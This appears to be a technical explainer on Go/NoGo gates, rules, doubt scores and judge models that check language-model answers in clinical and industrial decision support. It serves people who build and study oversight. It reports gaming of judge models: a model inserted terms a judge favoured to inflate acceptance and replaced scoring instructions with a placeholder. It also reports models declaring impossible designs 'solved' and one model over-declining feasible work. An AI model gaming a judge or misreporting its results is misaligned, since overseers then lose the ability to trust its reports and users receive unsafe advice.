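# Go/NoGo gates on language-model answers in safety-critical decision support

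## What a Go/NoGo gate is and the two mistakes it can make

A Go/NoGo gate is a component that checks a language model's answer before it reaches the person or machine that would use it. The gate returns either Go, which releases the answer, or NoGo, which withholds it. Engineers use these gates with models that support decisions in hospitals, pharmacies, chemical plants and other settings where acting on bad advice can injure people or damage equipment.

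Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, describe a gate for clinical advice that they built and tested at Duke University. The language model answers a question about a patient and also fills in a "safety card", a structured form that records the class of answer (such as general education or a treatment recommendation), the model's confidence, and the patient identifier it used to look up records. A separate program, which the researchers call a sentinel, then checks the answer, the card and the context against a set of fixed rules. An answer fails a rule if the card labels it as general education but the text contains a specific drug dose. If the patient identifier in a lookup differs from the one in the session, the sentinel blocks the answer immediately, with no second attempt. An answer that passes, either at once or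 after the model has repaired it, goes to the user. Otherwise, when clinicians are available to take over, the user sees a fixed sentence such as "Please consult your healthcare provider". The sentinel's five stages make up one gate, because only their combined verdict decides what the user sees.

An answer can pass every rule and still be wrong. An emergency physician who did not know the sentinel's decisions read 30 answers it had released and rated 5 as potentially harmful, 2 of them catastrophic. These answers contained errors of clinical reasoning that no rule covered, including a misread laboratory result and a missed acute neurological condition. The physician also read 20 cases in which the sentinel had stepped in, but saw only the advice to consult a provider, not the original answer, so the pilot does not show how many good answers the sentinel blocked. The pilot was also small,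 with one reviewer and 30 released answers, and the 95% interval for the potentially harmful share runs from about 7% to 34%.

### Four outcomes and five rates

An answer is either correct and safe or it is not, and the gate either releases it or withholds it. Two of the four possible outcomes are mistakes. A *missed error* is a wrong or unsafe answer that the gate releases. A *false rejection* is a correct and safe answer that the gate withholds.

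In a hypothetical case, a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. The gate rejects 90 of the wrong answers and 90 of the 900 correct ones.

| | Go | NoGo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 810 | 90 (false rejections) | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 10 (missed errors) | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

Five rates describe this table, and they differ mainly in what they divide by.

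| Rate | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | wrong answers as a share of all answers, before any gate acts | 100 / 1,000 = 10% |
| Miss rate | missed errors as a share of all wrong answers | 10 / 100 = 10% |
| False-rejection rate | false rejections as a share of all correct answers | 90 / 900 = 10% |
| Coverage | released answers as a share of all answers | 820 / 1,000 = 82% |
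| Released-error rate | wrong answers as a share of released answers | 10 / 820 = 1.2% |

With this gate, 1.2% of the answers shown to the user are wrong, compared with 10% without it. But in half of its 180 rejections, the gate blocked a correct answer. It is equally good at recognising correct and wrong answers, misjudging one in ten of each. The rejections split evenly because the model produces nine correct answers for every wrong one, so a tenth of the correct answers is the same number as nine tenths of the wrong ones.

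If *b* is the base rate, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-rejection rate, then coverage is *bm* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*), and the released-error rate is *bm* divided by coverage. Suppose a better model makes only 20 errors in 1,000 answers while *m* and *f* stay at 10% (a generous assumption, as the remaining errors may be harder to catch). The gate now releases 884 answers, of which 2 (0.2%) are errors. Of its 116 rejections, 98 (84%) are false, so the gate looks much worse to the people who handle its rejections, even though its miss and false-rejection rates haven't changed.

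*MedGuardBench* (2026) tests how well models check whether a prescription is safe for a particular patient. The best models miss about 2–4% of unsafe prescriptions and flag 7–12% of safe ones. At the example's base rate, that would mean 2 to 4 missed errors and 63 to 108 false rejections per 1,000 answers. The benchmark's labels come from noisy rules, and its developers advise treating the false-rejection rates as upper bounds.

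A low number of missed errors is little evidence by itself that a gate works well. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that withholding answers at random also reduces the number of wrong answers released, without improving any decision. In the example, a gate that rejected 180 answers at random would release about 82 of the 100 errors, and its released-error rate would stay at 10%. A gate that withholds everything has a miss rate of zero and a coverage of zero. Its released-error rate is undefined because there are no released answers to divide by, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes for a model that always abstains.

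Much of this vocabulary comes from research on classifiers with a reject option, which Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) extended to neural networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. Researchers in that field call the released-error rate "selective risk". *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) writes the system as a pair of functions (*f*, *g*), where *f* produces the answer and *g* outputs 1 to release it or 0 to hold it back. Builders of applied systems use different terms. In *A Safety-Gated Multimodal AI Backend for Mental-Health Support* (2026), the "leakage rate" corresponds to the miss rate and the "over-block rate" to the false-rejection rate. However, this system uses the user's level of risk to decide whether to generate a reply at all, so the two rates are fractions of high-risk and low-risk cases,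 respectively, rather than of wrong and correct answers.

### What a gate is not

Developers can train or instruct a model to decline on its own by saying that it does not know or cannot help. Coverage and released-error rate also apply to such a model. But the same model then produces both the answer and the decision to withhold it, so it is hard to inspect or replace one without affecting the other. Published refusal rates also may not be comparable with a gate's false-rejection rate. *TRIDENT* (2025), a benchmark for finance, medicine and law, reports a "false rejection rate" below 1% for general and specialised models on 2,000 safe prompts per field. This is the share of safe prompts refused, whereas a gate's false-rejection rate is the share of correct answers withheld. A model that answered all 2,000 prompts would therefore score 0% on TRIDENT's measure even if half its answers were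 wrong.

Filters for offensive or harmful content sort text by topic and intent. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports tests in which the filters Llama-Guard and ShieldGemma were given only the user's question. Both blocked more than 98% of harmful questions, but Llama-Guard also blocked 64 harmless clinical questions, a rate of 6.4%. Because neither filter was given the answers, they could not have caught a wrong dose in reply to a harmless question. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) applied three filters that do check replies to 258 therapy dialogues, 104 of which were of low quality. Two filters flagged 1–2% of the annotated material, and the third, Llama Guard 3, flagged 28%. About nine in ten of Llama Guard 3's flags came from its "Specialized Advice" category, which treats medical, legal and financial advice as unsafe content. Decision support is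 meant to give specialised advice, so a filter of this kind would withhold good answers as well as bad ones.

In software engineering, a gate is usually a decision on whether a whole version may move forward. *GoNoGo* (Khoee, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo Group in which language-model agents write and run queries on vehicle test data. A release manager reads the resulting tables and decides whether the vehicle software is ready for the next stage, such as moving from a closed test track to open roads. The decision is about the vehicle software, and the language model only supplies evidence for it.

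Newer release gates judge language-model applications, but they still judge a whole version at a time. Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, assign each version of an application that answers from a company's documents to one of four states: promote, manual review, block or not evaluable. Maiorano's gate (2026), described in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, promotes, holds or rolls back a build based on its results on a bank of test questions. One condition for promotion is success on at least 80% of the test tasks, so a build can be promoted even if it fails one task in five. A gate on single answers has to catch such failures one at a time, in live use and without an answer key.

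A human reviewer can also stop a bad answer, but only after reading it, and reading it can sway their judgement. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), a clinician assessed 277 patients with the model's output in view, and the researchers suspect that this anchored the clinician and inflated their agreement with the model. A gate acts before the user reads anything. People are usually involved after the gate has acted, either as users of the answers it releases or as the *fallback*, the arrangement for what happens after a NoGo.

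### Why the gate is separate from the model

Instructing the model takes less work than building a second component. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a dialogue model instructed to give no individual medical advice. Its developers considered this "an insufficient safeguard" because worried patients press for a diagnosis and a model tuned to be helpful may give one. They added an agent that screens every reply before the patient sees it. This agent is more than a gate because it also revises offending replies, up to three times per turn.

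Having the model check its own answers works in some settings and fails in others. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested this with small models on multiple-choice questions. On school science questions, releasing only the 80% of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers with the highest self-check confidence gave an error rate of 27.1%, against 36.9% with a baseline score based on the model's word probabilities. On questions about popular misconceptions, the self-check lowered the error rate less, from 44.4% to 39.5%, and another probability score did better, at 37.5%. A self-check can do harm if it gives wrong answers higher confidence than right ones, and a model is likely to repeat a misconception when it checks its answer.

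The best evidence for a separate check comes from a working pharmacy. In *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared two systems that turn a prescriber's notes into directions for Amazon Pharmacy patients. Their own system, MEDIC, produces no output when a fixed rule fails, for example because the direction conflicts with the drug catalogue or lacks a frequency. It let about 80% of cases through. The other system was a language model that the researchers had trained on 1.5 million past directions, with no such rules to check its output. On the cases that MEDIC let through, the language model made 0.58 times as many errors as MEDIC. Over all 1,200 prescriptions it made 1.51 times as many, because it also produced directions for the difficult cases, with misleadingly high confidence scores. Part of MEDIC's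 advantage came from leaving the remaining fifth of the directions for technicians to write, and the comparison doesn't count that work.

*Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on software agents, sets three conditions for a gate to be separate from the worker it checks: the two are distinct objects, the gate does not read the worker's own account of its work, and the worker cannot edit the gate's code. A checking step in the same code base as the worker typically meets only the first condition. If the step also reads the worker's account, a model can influence the decision by describing its work persuasively. The Duke sentinel does not fully meet the second condition, because many of its rules read a card that the model fills in about itself. Its rule that searches the text for drug doses offers some protection against a mislabelled card.

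Even a gate that meets all three conditions can share the model's errors, for example if both rely on the same outdated drug list. Control engineers have long let a trusted module overrule a controller they could not verify, and they face the same limit.

### What counts as a wrong answer

Every rate above except coverage depends on someone having decided which answers are wrong, and that requires checking more than the stated facts. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for scoring industrial advice offline, describes a heat-producing reactor that loses its cooling. A model may name the fault correctly and still recommend a step that breaks the operating procedure, relies on a suspect flow measurement, exceeds the authority the plant has given the model, or comes too late. Misra and colleagues call this a hidden action failure. A model that cannot identify the fault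 but advises the operator to hold, verify or escalate may have given the right advice. A gate that checked only the diagnosis would release the dangerous recommendation and withhold the sound one.

In the NHS evaluation, the system flagged all 206 patients in whom the clinician found a significant prescribing problem. But according to *MDIA* (2026), which cites the evaluation, it resolved only 46.9% of cases completely, and its main failure was applying guidelines without regard to the patient's circumstances.

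An answer whose statements are all true and whose steps are all harmless is still wrong if it leaves out the urgent step. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) is a benchmark built on 100 clinical cases, with 12,747 annotations of individual actions that 29 physicians helped to produce. It includes a "do nothing" option to measure the harm of inaction. That option is also a useful baseline for judging the gate, because a NoGo with no fallback leaves the user without advice.

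The definition can greatly change the figures. Suppose the reviewers in the 1,000-answer example had checked only facts, and 45 of the 810 correct answers that the gate released proposed an action the operator had no authority to take. Counting those 45 as wrong raises the missed errors from 10 to 55 and the released-error rate from 1.2% to 6.7%, even though the gate's verdicts stay the same.

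## What the gate checks: coded rules, doubt scores and judge models

A gate in live use has no answer key, so it needs other evidence of whether an answer is wrong. Coded rules compare the answer with known limits, procedures or source documents. A doubt score estimates how likely the model is to be wrong, often from how much its answers vary. A judge model is a second language model, or a separate call to the same one, that evaluates the answer. A gate can combine these checks, and each added check can change both the miss rate and the false-rejection rate.

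### Hard rules over a structured record

Programs are bad at checking free text, so ADMITBench, Misra and colleagues' framework for industrial advice, first converts the model's answer into a record with eight groups of fields: the proposed action and its settings, the diagnosis, the evidence cited, the checks already made, the model's authority, its confidence, the options for reversing the action or recovering from it, and the data an auditor would need.

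The authority field takes one of three values. At A0 (advisory) the model may explain, set priorities, recommend verification and suggest escalation, but it may not issue an instruction to operate the plant directly. At A1 (supervised) it may propose limited corrective actions for a person to approve, provided the procedure's preconditions hold. At A2 (constrained autonomous) it may propose actions from a predefined set, within fixed operating limits. Authority can be reduced during an incident, for example when sensor data become unreliable, but it can't be raised on the basis of a model answer that describes a bolder step as necessary.

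A program then checks the record in five tiers against a plant profile, a set of files where engineers have encoded the plant's equipment, hazards and procedures. The failures in the last column are hypothetical and based on the example of the reactor that loses its cooling.

| Tier | What the rules check | A record that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The record is complete and matches the plant profile | It names a valve that the plant does not have |
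| T1 | The evidence is available, current and consistent with the plant's state | It relies on a flow reading marked as suspect |
| T2 | The record recognises the hazard well enough to justify the action, or hands the decision upward | It recommends more feed and ignores the lost cooling |
| T3 | The model's authority, the procedure and the plant's state allow the action | At A0, it orders a valve opened |
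| T4 | The predicted physical consequences stay within safe limits for a set period | The reactor overheats before the action takes effect |

The five tiers work as groups of hard rules inside one gate, because a record has to pass all of them, although Misra and colleagues call each tier a "hard gate". Advice to hold, verify or escalate can also pass. The plant profile or the evaluator's settings determine how far ahead the T4 check extends, so a model can't exclude delayed overheating from the check by declaring a shorter period.

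ADMITBench scores only records that pass all five tiers, so a good result in one tier cannot make up for a failure in another. The score is 0.15*s*₁ + 0.15*s*₂ + 0.20*s*₃ + 0.30*s*₄ + 0.20*s*₅, where *s*₁ to *s*₄ rate the quality of the record in T1 to T4 and *s*₅ rates the usefulness of the action, all from 0 to 1. If a recommendation is perfect except that it exceeds the model's authority, *s*₃ is 0 and the rest are 1. ADMITBench leaves this recommendation out of the ranking, whereas a plain weighted average would give it 0.80 and might rank it above a permitted action that is less useful.

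The same record always gets the same verdict if the software version, plant profile and simulator settings stay the same. The verdict can still be wrong if the engineers wrote poor rules or the profile is incomplete. The record also contains the model's own claims, a weakness it shares with the safety card in the Duke system. Misra and colleagues partly address this by trusting evidence because of its source, such as a plant sensor channel, and never because the model calls it reliable.

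ADMITBench is a draft white paper by authors from the company Refiant and Imperial College London, and it reports no model results. The authors wrote both plant profiles, one for a reactor and one for a distillation column, as part of the same project. So there is no evidence yet of how many dangerous recommendations its rules would catch or how many sound ones they would reject.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes HAIMEDA, a system that helps an expert witness write damage reports on medical devices. After the language model drafts a chapter, a program extracts dates, numbers and identifiers from the draft and the case file and compares them exactly. It accepts 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 as the same date but flags an identifier that differs from the source. Free-text statements rarely match word for word, so the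 program compares them using a combination of five similarity measures, including shared words and closeness of meaning. It looks for content in the draft that the case file does not support and content in the case file that the draft leaves out.

Sigloch and Benzmüller inserted false content into some test reports and removed facts from others, with 100 test runs for each type of check.

| Content | Invented content detected | Missing content detected |
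|---|---|---|
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Free-text statements | 72% | 65% |

Even the exact comparison missed 17% of invented values, perhaps because it can only compare values that its search patterns find. Statements are harder to check because a false one can be worded much like a true one. Omissions are harder still because the draft contains no sentence to compare. The researchers also ran correct statements through the checks, but their table of results gives only detection rates, not how often the checks wrongly rejected those statements.

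Rules can make requirements conditional or accept alternatives. Before HAIMEDA's model writes, another set of rules checks the input. If the input contains a safety-critical term, it must also name a failure mode and a risk category. Another rule requires either the device type, serial number and category, or the category, a description of the damage and the party involved. These rules found every missing requirement in the tests. A gate could apply rules of the same form to an answer, for example by requiring a monitoring plan whenever the answer names a high-risk drug.

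### Scores of doubt

A coded rule needs something to compare the answer with, such as a limit or a source document, but a doubt score can work without such a reference. The gate calculates a doubt score *r* for each answer and releases the answer only if *r* is no higher than a threshold *τ*. Choosing *τ* is a separate problem that requires labelled cases, but no *τ* will work well unless wrong answers tend to get higher scores than correct ones.

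The score that takes the least computation uses token probabilities and needs no extra run of the model. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each. The score is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, so it is low if every token had a high probability. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 scores −(ln 0.9 + ln 0.5)/2, or about 0.40. The score also rises when there are several likely ways to word an answer, even if they all state the same fact.

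Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, regardless of wording. The gate asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in token choice, and groups answers that imply each other. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, the semantic entropy is −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ. Suppose a gate asks ten times for the maximum daily dose of a drug. If all ten answers give the same dose, the entropy is 0. If six give one dose, three give another and one gives a third dose, it is about 0.90. The drawback is the extra computation needed to generate several answers to every question and compare their meanings.

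To build a trained error predictor, developers collect questions, label the model's answers as correct or wrong, and fit a small classifier to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the question. The classifier then estimates the probability that the model will answer a new question correctly. This requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell a model as an online service may not provide. A predictor that uses only the activations from the question also gives every answer to that question the same score, so it can't detect an error in a particular answer.

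*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compares these scores on four models and three question sets, two of them biomedical. It measures how often a wrong answer gets a higher doubt score than a correct one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On general-knowledge questions, semantic entropy did better than the error predictor for a Llama model (0.884 against 0.813) and worse for a Qwen model (0.844 against 0.888).

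Qwen's results show why entropy alone is inadequate. On many questions, its answers all had the same meaning, so semantic entropy was close to zero, but some of these answers were wrong. A model that has learned a misconception can repeat it in every sample. Phillips and colleagues call such answers "confidently wrong". The error predictor gave different scores to questions with nearly the same entropy, often assigning higher doubt to the wrong answers.

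Changing the threshold cannot fix this problem. Suppose that in the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, 500 correct answers and 40 wrong ones have an entropy of exactly zero. The strictest threshold that releases any answers releases all 540, and 7.4% of them are wrong. If the operator needs a released-error rate of 2%, the gate has to withhold every answer. Phillips and colleagues found this kind of limit with a Ministral model on biomedical questions, where entropy-based scores could not bring the released-error rate down to 15% without giving up nearly all coverage.

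Their remedy was a second small classifier that combines an entropy score and the error predictor's score into one number. It ranked answers better than entropy alone in most tests and usually brought the actual error rate closer to the target. The main exception was semantic entropy on the hardest medical questions, where adding the predictor did not reliably help the gate meet its target. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters and the questions had short answers, so the benefit for large models and long clinical advice is unknown.

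Semantic entropy also doesn't measure whether an action is permitted. A model with no authority to operate any valve can still recommend opening the same one ten times out of ten. The hard rules in T3 would catch this.

### A second model as judge

Some requirements are easy to state in words but hard to code. *Output guardrails* (2024) records how the team behind GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, handled such requirements in July 2024. Adversarial testing had exposed problems that the team did not think better instructions to the model could solve. The team decided to send every answer to GPT-4o, then a leading model, with instructions for several checks in a single call. Separate calls would have made it clearer which check failed, but they would have cost more and slowed the service. The team accepted that one complex set of instructions might work less well, and planned to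 monitor the false-positive rate in the pilot.

Judges are most useful for questions of meaning. In *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026), a model answers questions by searching a set of paragraphs in several steps. Coded checks first confirm, among other things, that the answer exists, has the right type (a person for a "who" question) and is not an error message. A judge then checks whether the evidence supports the answer. In exploratory runs with larger models, the judge rejected fluent answers that had passed every coded check. Some were about the wrong person or place, and others gave a plausible name that the model had guessed, not found in the text.

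Afoud and Wu's controlled pilot provides little evidence about this benefit. It had 47 runs on five questions with a small model that never gave a confident wrong answer, so the judge had none to catch. Coded checks led to eight of the nine corrections. The judge's only correction was to an answer that was just a placeholder, and Afoud and Wu then wrote a three-line rule to catch that error. They recommend running a judge during development, writing rules for the errors it repeatedly catches, and keeping it in live use for questions of meaning. A separate judge for plans rejected all five it reviewed, usually because the plan did not guarantee that two things would turn out to be the same. No plan can guarantee what a search will find, so this judge would also reject good plans.

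Judge models can be biased towards passing bad answers or towards rejecting good ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on months of work with systems in which one model rewrites another's instructions and a judge scores the results. One judge gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional style, although the program kept reserving memory without releasing it and would eventually crash. A human expert gave it 1. In a gate, the judge's score would be a missed error. Two other cases would be false rejections. In a contract review, a judge marked a model wrong for not flagging a stray semicolon, although the model had correctly flagged an illegal 36-month term. Another judge failed a correct explanation because it lacked an expected phrase.

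Wahi tried to improve a judge of code quality by rewriting its scoring instructions. Over four rounds, its exact agreement with reference scores fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. He then required the judge to write its reasons before its score, with the scoring criteria unchanged, and agreement rose to 51.9%. He thinks a judge that gives its score first then justifies it. This is a field report by one author, and a model calibrated on human scores produced the reference scores for 39 of the 54 code directories. The result is a good reason to test the order of a judge's output, but it does not establish how large the effect would be elsewhere.

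A judge's score can also look more exact than it is. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an example built at the University of York with the help of a hospital anaesthetist. One model writes a risk assessment for a patient due to have surgery, other models write assessments as specialists, and a judge compares them. The judge bases 30% of its score on the share of risks covered, 30% on critical items, 20% on correctness and precision, 10% on the order of priorities and 10% on the recommended actions. It must "penalise" inaccuracies, but its instructions don't specify by how much or define when the evidence supports a statement.

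Weighting creates the problem that ADMITBench avoids. If the assessment misses one critical item, its score for critical items can be at most 0.40, but with full marks elsewhere the total would still be 82 out of 100, in the "medium" band. Clegg and colleagues therefore cap the total at 69 after a major miss and send the case to a person. The cap works only if a specialist model has identified the item. Their example is a patient who once received bleomycin, a cancer drug that can leave the lungs vulnerable to high levels of oxygen under anaesthetic, even years later. If the anaesthetist model and the specialist model both omit this risk, their assessments agree and the score can be high. The paper gives no error rates for the judge.

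A model that can calculate a limit may still not apply it when solving a problem. *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 12 models on engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks. Some of the stated loads would have collapsed the beam, and some of the speeds would have burst the disk, so part of the requested answer did not exist. The models could report "solved" or "cannot solve". In separate questions, they calculated the limits themselves.

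Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each rejected at most 2 of 20 impossible beams, though each had solved at least 19 of the 20 possible ones. Calculation errors don't explain why they accepted loads 10 to 30% beyond collapse, because their typical error in calculating a limit was at most 0.014%. In one case, with a load factor of 2.211 and a limit of about 1.701, Opus 5 wrote that the load exceeded the limit but still gave a result and reported "solved". Three other models, Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6 Astra, rejected all 38 impossible designs in the main test and none of the 38 possible ones.

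The form of the question made a large difference. On new designs, Opus 5 accepted 21 of 40 impossible cases when it had to give a full answer with one overall status. When Yang and Wang asked only whether the load or speed was feasible, it rejected all 40 and raised no false alarms. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which they tested only on beams, also rejected all 20 impossible cases without a false alarm. A gate could include a separate feasibility question instead of relying on the status in the full answer. Yang and Wang recommend testing this before relying on it, and their models were solving problems rather than judging another model's solutions.

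Pressing models to be cautious is a less reliable remedy. Yang and Wang told the models that a wrong answer would lose nine points, a correct one would earn one, and declining would earn none. Opus 4.8 then rejected all 18 impossible disks, up from 5, without a false alarm. But Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, declined 16 of the 20 possible beams.

### How combined checks change both mistakes

Suppose a gate returns NoGo if any of its checks flags the answer. If each of *n* checks catches a share *c* of wrong answers and falsely rejects a share *f* of correct ones, and their mistakes are independent, the gate catches 1 − (1 − *c*)ⁿ of the wrong answers and rejects 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ of the correct ones. Five checks that each catch 40% of wrong answers together catch 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. If each falsely rejects 3% of correct answers, the gate rejects 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14%, of them.

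For 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, the figures are as follows.

| Independent rules | Missed errors | False rejections | Released-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 27 | 6.4% |
| 2 | 36 | 53 | 4.1% |
| 5 | 8 | 127 | 1.0% |
| 10 | fewer than 1 | 236 | 0.1% |

Each new rule stops fewer errors than the last, but the number of correct answers it blocks falls only slowly. The first rule stops 40 errors and blocks 27 correct answers. The fifth stops about 5 more errors and blocks 24 more correct answers. The tenth stops, on average, less than half an error and blocks about 20 more correct answers. A rule that looks harmless when tested alone can therefore be a poor addition to a gate that already has many rules.

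A gate can also require checks to agree before it rejects an answer. If two of these rules must both object, the gate rejects only about 0.1% of correct answers, but it catches just 16% of wrong ones. This suits cases where a false rejection does more harm than a missed error.

These calculations assume that the checks are independent, which is often unrealistic. Suppose that half of the wrong answers come from an outdated drug list that every check relies on, so no check can detect them. Each check still catches 40% of all errors, which is 80% of the detectable half. Two checks together catch 48%, and five catch almost 50%, instead of the 92% expected if the checks were independent. With five checks, the gate therefore misses 50 errors in 1,000 answers instead of 8. It catches only about 10 percentage points more errors than a single check would, yet it still blocks 14% of correct answers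 if the checks' false rejections remain independent.

Coded rules can all miss the same error when they all check the same thing. In one of Afoud and Wu's runs, the model had to identify an Italian navigator to find his son. It chose the wrong person at the second of four steps and arrived at James Cook at the third. Each result existed, had the right type and appeared in the retrieved text, so the checks on single steps passed. No check tested whether one step's result fitted the next.

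A judge may miss the same errors as the model it checks, particularly if it is the same model. Afoud and Wu used one model for both roles and blame this for their judge's weakness. They suggest using a stronger model as the judge, or limiting the judge to questions for which the coded checks supply the evidence. Both proposals are plausible, but their pilot tested neither. The pilot also did not measure how often the judge and the model it checked made the same mistake, and neither did Clegg and colleagues for their risk assessments.

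Phillips and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging for doubt scores. The correlation between semantic entropy and the error predictor ranged from 0.34 to 0.54 across the four models, so the two scores carried partly different information. That correlation covers correct and wrong answers together. To learn what a second check adds to a gate, its builders need to run both checks on the same labelled answers, then count the wrong answers that pass both and the correct answers that at least one rejects.

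### When a rule and a judge disagree

A coded rule may reject an answer that the judge model approves. Wahi's principle is that the rule's rejection then overrides the judge's approval. He uses this principle for proposed changes to a model's instructions. His system applies a change only if it passes every coded check and the judge approves it. It then tests the changed instructions and keeps them only if the model passes at least as many training cases as before.

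In a gate on answers, the same condition gives the following verdicts.

| | Judge approves | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **All rules pass** | Go | NoGo |
| **Any rule fails** | NoGo | NoGo |

The judge can block an answer that passes the rules, but it can't approve one that fails them. Adding a judge to an existing set of rules can therefore lower the miss rate but never the false-rejection rate. Wahi and Afoud and Wu both run the coded checks first, because they cost almost nothing, and call the judge only if the checks pass.

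The main argument for this order is that wording can sway a judge. In one of Wahi's systems, the model that rewrote instructions identified terms the judge favoured and added an instruction to use them in every explanation. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the working model became no better at finding defects. A similar problem could arise in a gate that returns the judge's objections to the model for another attempt. Wording has no effect on a rule that compares two numbers. Such a rule would have stopped the beam answer, which had a load factor of 2.211 and a limit of 1.701, whatever status the model reported. When Yang and Wang gave Opus 5 a programming tool, it accepted 28 impossible cases, and in 22 of them its code had printed a limit below the stated load or speed, so the numbers needed for the comparison were already available.

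In a gate, the code around the judge has to count an unreadable or missing verdict as NoGo. An early version of one of Wahi's systems instead filled in a default of 3 out of 5 for each missing score. When a model replaced the judge's scoring instructions with a placeholder, the judge returned text without scores. The defaults happened to be closer to the human scores than the judge's real scores had been, so the system selected the broken instructions as an improvement.

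Wahi counted 13 cases in about 50 rounds in which deterministic checks rejected or reversed a change. The count does not show how many of these changes the judge would have approved, so it can't measure how much the order of precedence contributed. This order can also block correct answers. For example, a rule might reject a correct dose because the answer gives it in micrograms and the drug list uses milligrams. A judge model might classify the doses as equal, but it can't release the answer. The gate will reject every answer of that kind until engineers correct the rule.

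## What each mistake costs and where the cut-off should lie

A stricter gate releases fewer wrong answers but blocks more correct ones. How strict it should be depends on how much worse it is to release a wrong answer than to block a correct one.

### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that a particular answer is wrong. Let *M* be the cost of a missed error, *F* the cost of a false rejection and *H* the cost of handling any NoGo, such as a pharmacist's time. Releasing the answer costs *pM* on average, and withholding it costs (1 − *p*)*F* + *H*. The gate should therefore release the answer when

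*pM* < (1 − *p*)*F* + *H*, or equivalently *p* < (*F* + *H*) / (*M* + *F*).

If a missed error costs 100, a false rejection costs 5 and handling is free, the cut-off is a 5/105, or 4.8%, chance of error. An answer with a 3% chance of being wrong costs 3 on average to release and 4.85 to withhold, so the gate returns Go. At a 10% chance, the costs are 10 and 4.5, so it returns NoGo. The unit doesn't matter, because the cut-off depends only on the 20 to 1 ratio. A handling cost of 2 raises the cut-off to 6.7%, because it is added to every NoGo.

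Both *M* and *F* depend on the fallback. If a specialist can take over within minutes, a false rejection may cost 5. At night, with nobody available, it might cost 50, which would raise the cut-off to 33%. The costs also vary with the type of answer. If a wrong drug dose costs 1,000 and a false rejection costs 5, the gate should reject any dose with more than a 0.5% chance of being wrong. A single cut-off for all answers would be too lenient for doses or too strict for general education answers.

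The same calculation shows when a hard rule is worth adding, with *p* now the share of wrong answers among those that only the new rule would reject. In the earlier example, the rules are independent, and each catches 40% of wrong answers and rejects 3% of correct ones. If a missed error costs 20 times as much as a false rejection, each of the first eight rules saves more than it costs. The ninth prevents about 0.7 missed errors, saving 67, but adds about 21 false rejections, which cost 106.

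Chow's rule, published in 1970, is the special case in which every rejection costs the same, whether the withheld answer was right or wrong. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state it with an error cost of 1 and a rejection cost of *c*. Setting *M* = 1, *F* = 0 and *H* = *c* in the cost rule gives *p* < *c*, so a classifier should reject a case if its most likely answer has a probability of 1 − *c* or less. With *c* = 0.2, it should answer only if that probability is above 80%. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that the exact probability then doesn't matter, because 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. A gate likewise needs good estimates of *p* mainly near its cut-off.

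With costs of 100 for an error and 5 for any rejection, Chow's rule gives a cut-off of 5%, close to the 4.8% above. The difference grows when the costs are closer together. If an error costs 10, the cut-off is 50% when every rejection costs 5 and 33% when only false rejections do.

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, give a more general form of Chow's threshold, (*w*ᵣ − *w*_c) / (*w*ₑ − *w*_c), where *w*ᵣ, *w*_c and *w*ₑ are the costs of a rejection, a correct answer and an error. If a correct answer brings a benefit of 5 (a cost of −5), a rejection costs nothing and an error costs 100, the threshold is again 5/105. The threshold is the same whether the operator counts the lost benefit as a cost of rejection or the benefit as a gain from release, but counting it both ways would make the gate too lenient.

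Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose the same rule for tests of language models. The test instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds *t*, with one point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know" and a loss of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. With *t* = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, the same scoring that Yang and Wang used for impossible engineering designs. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. Models tuned for these scores may therefore guess more often, leaving more guesses for the gate to catch.

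### Discrimination and caution

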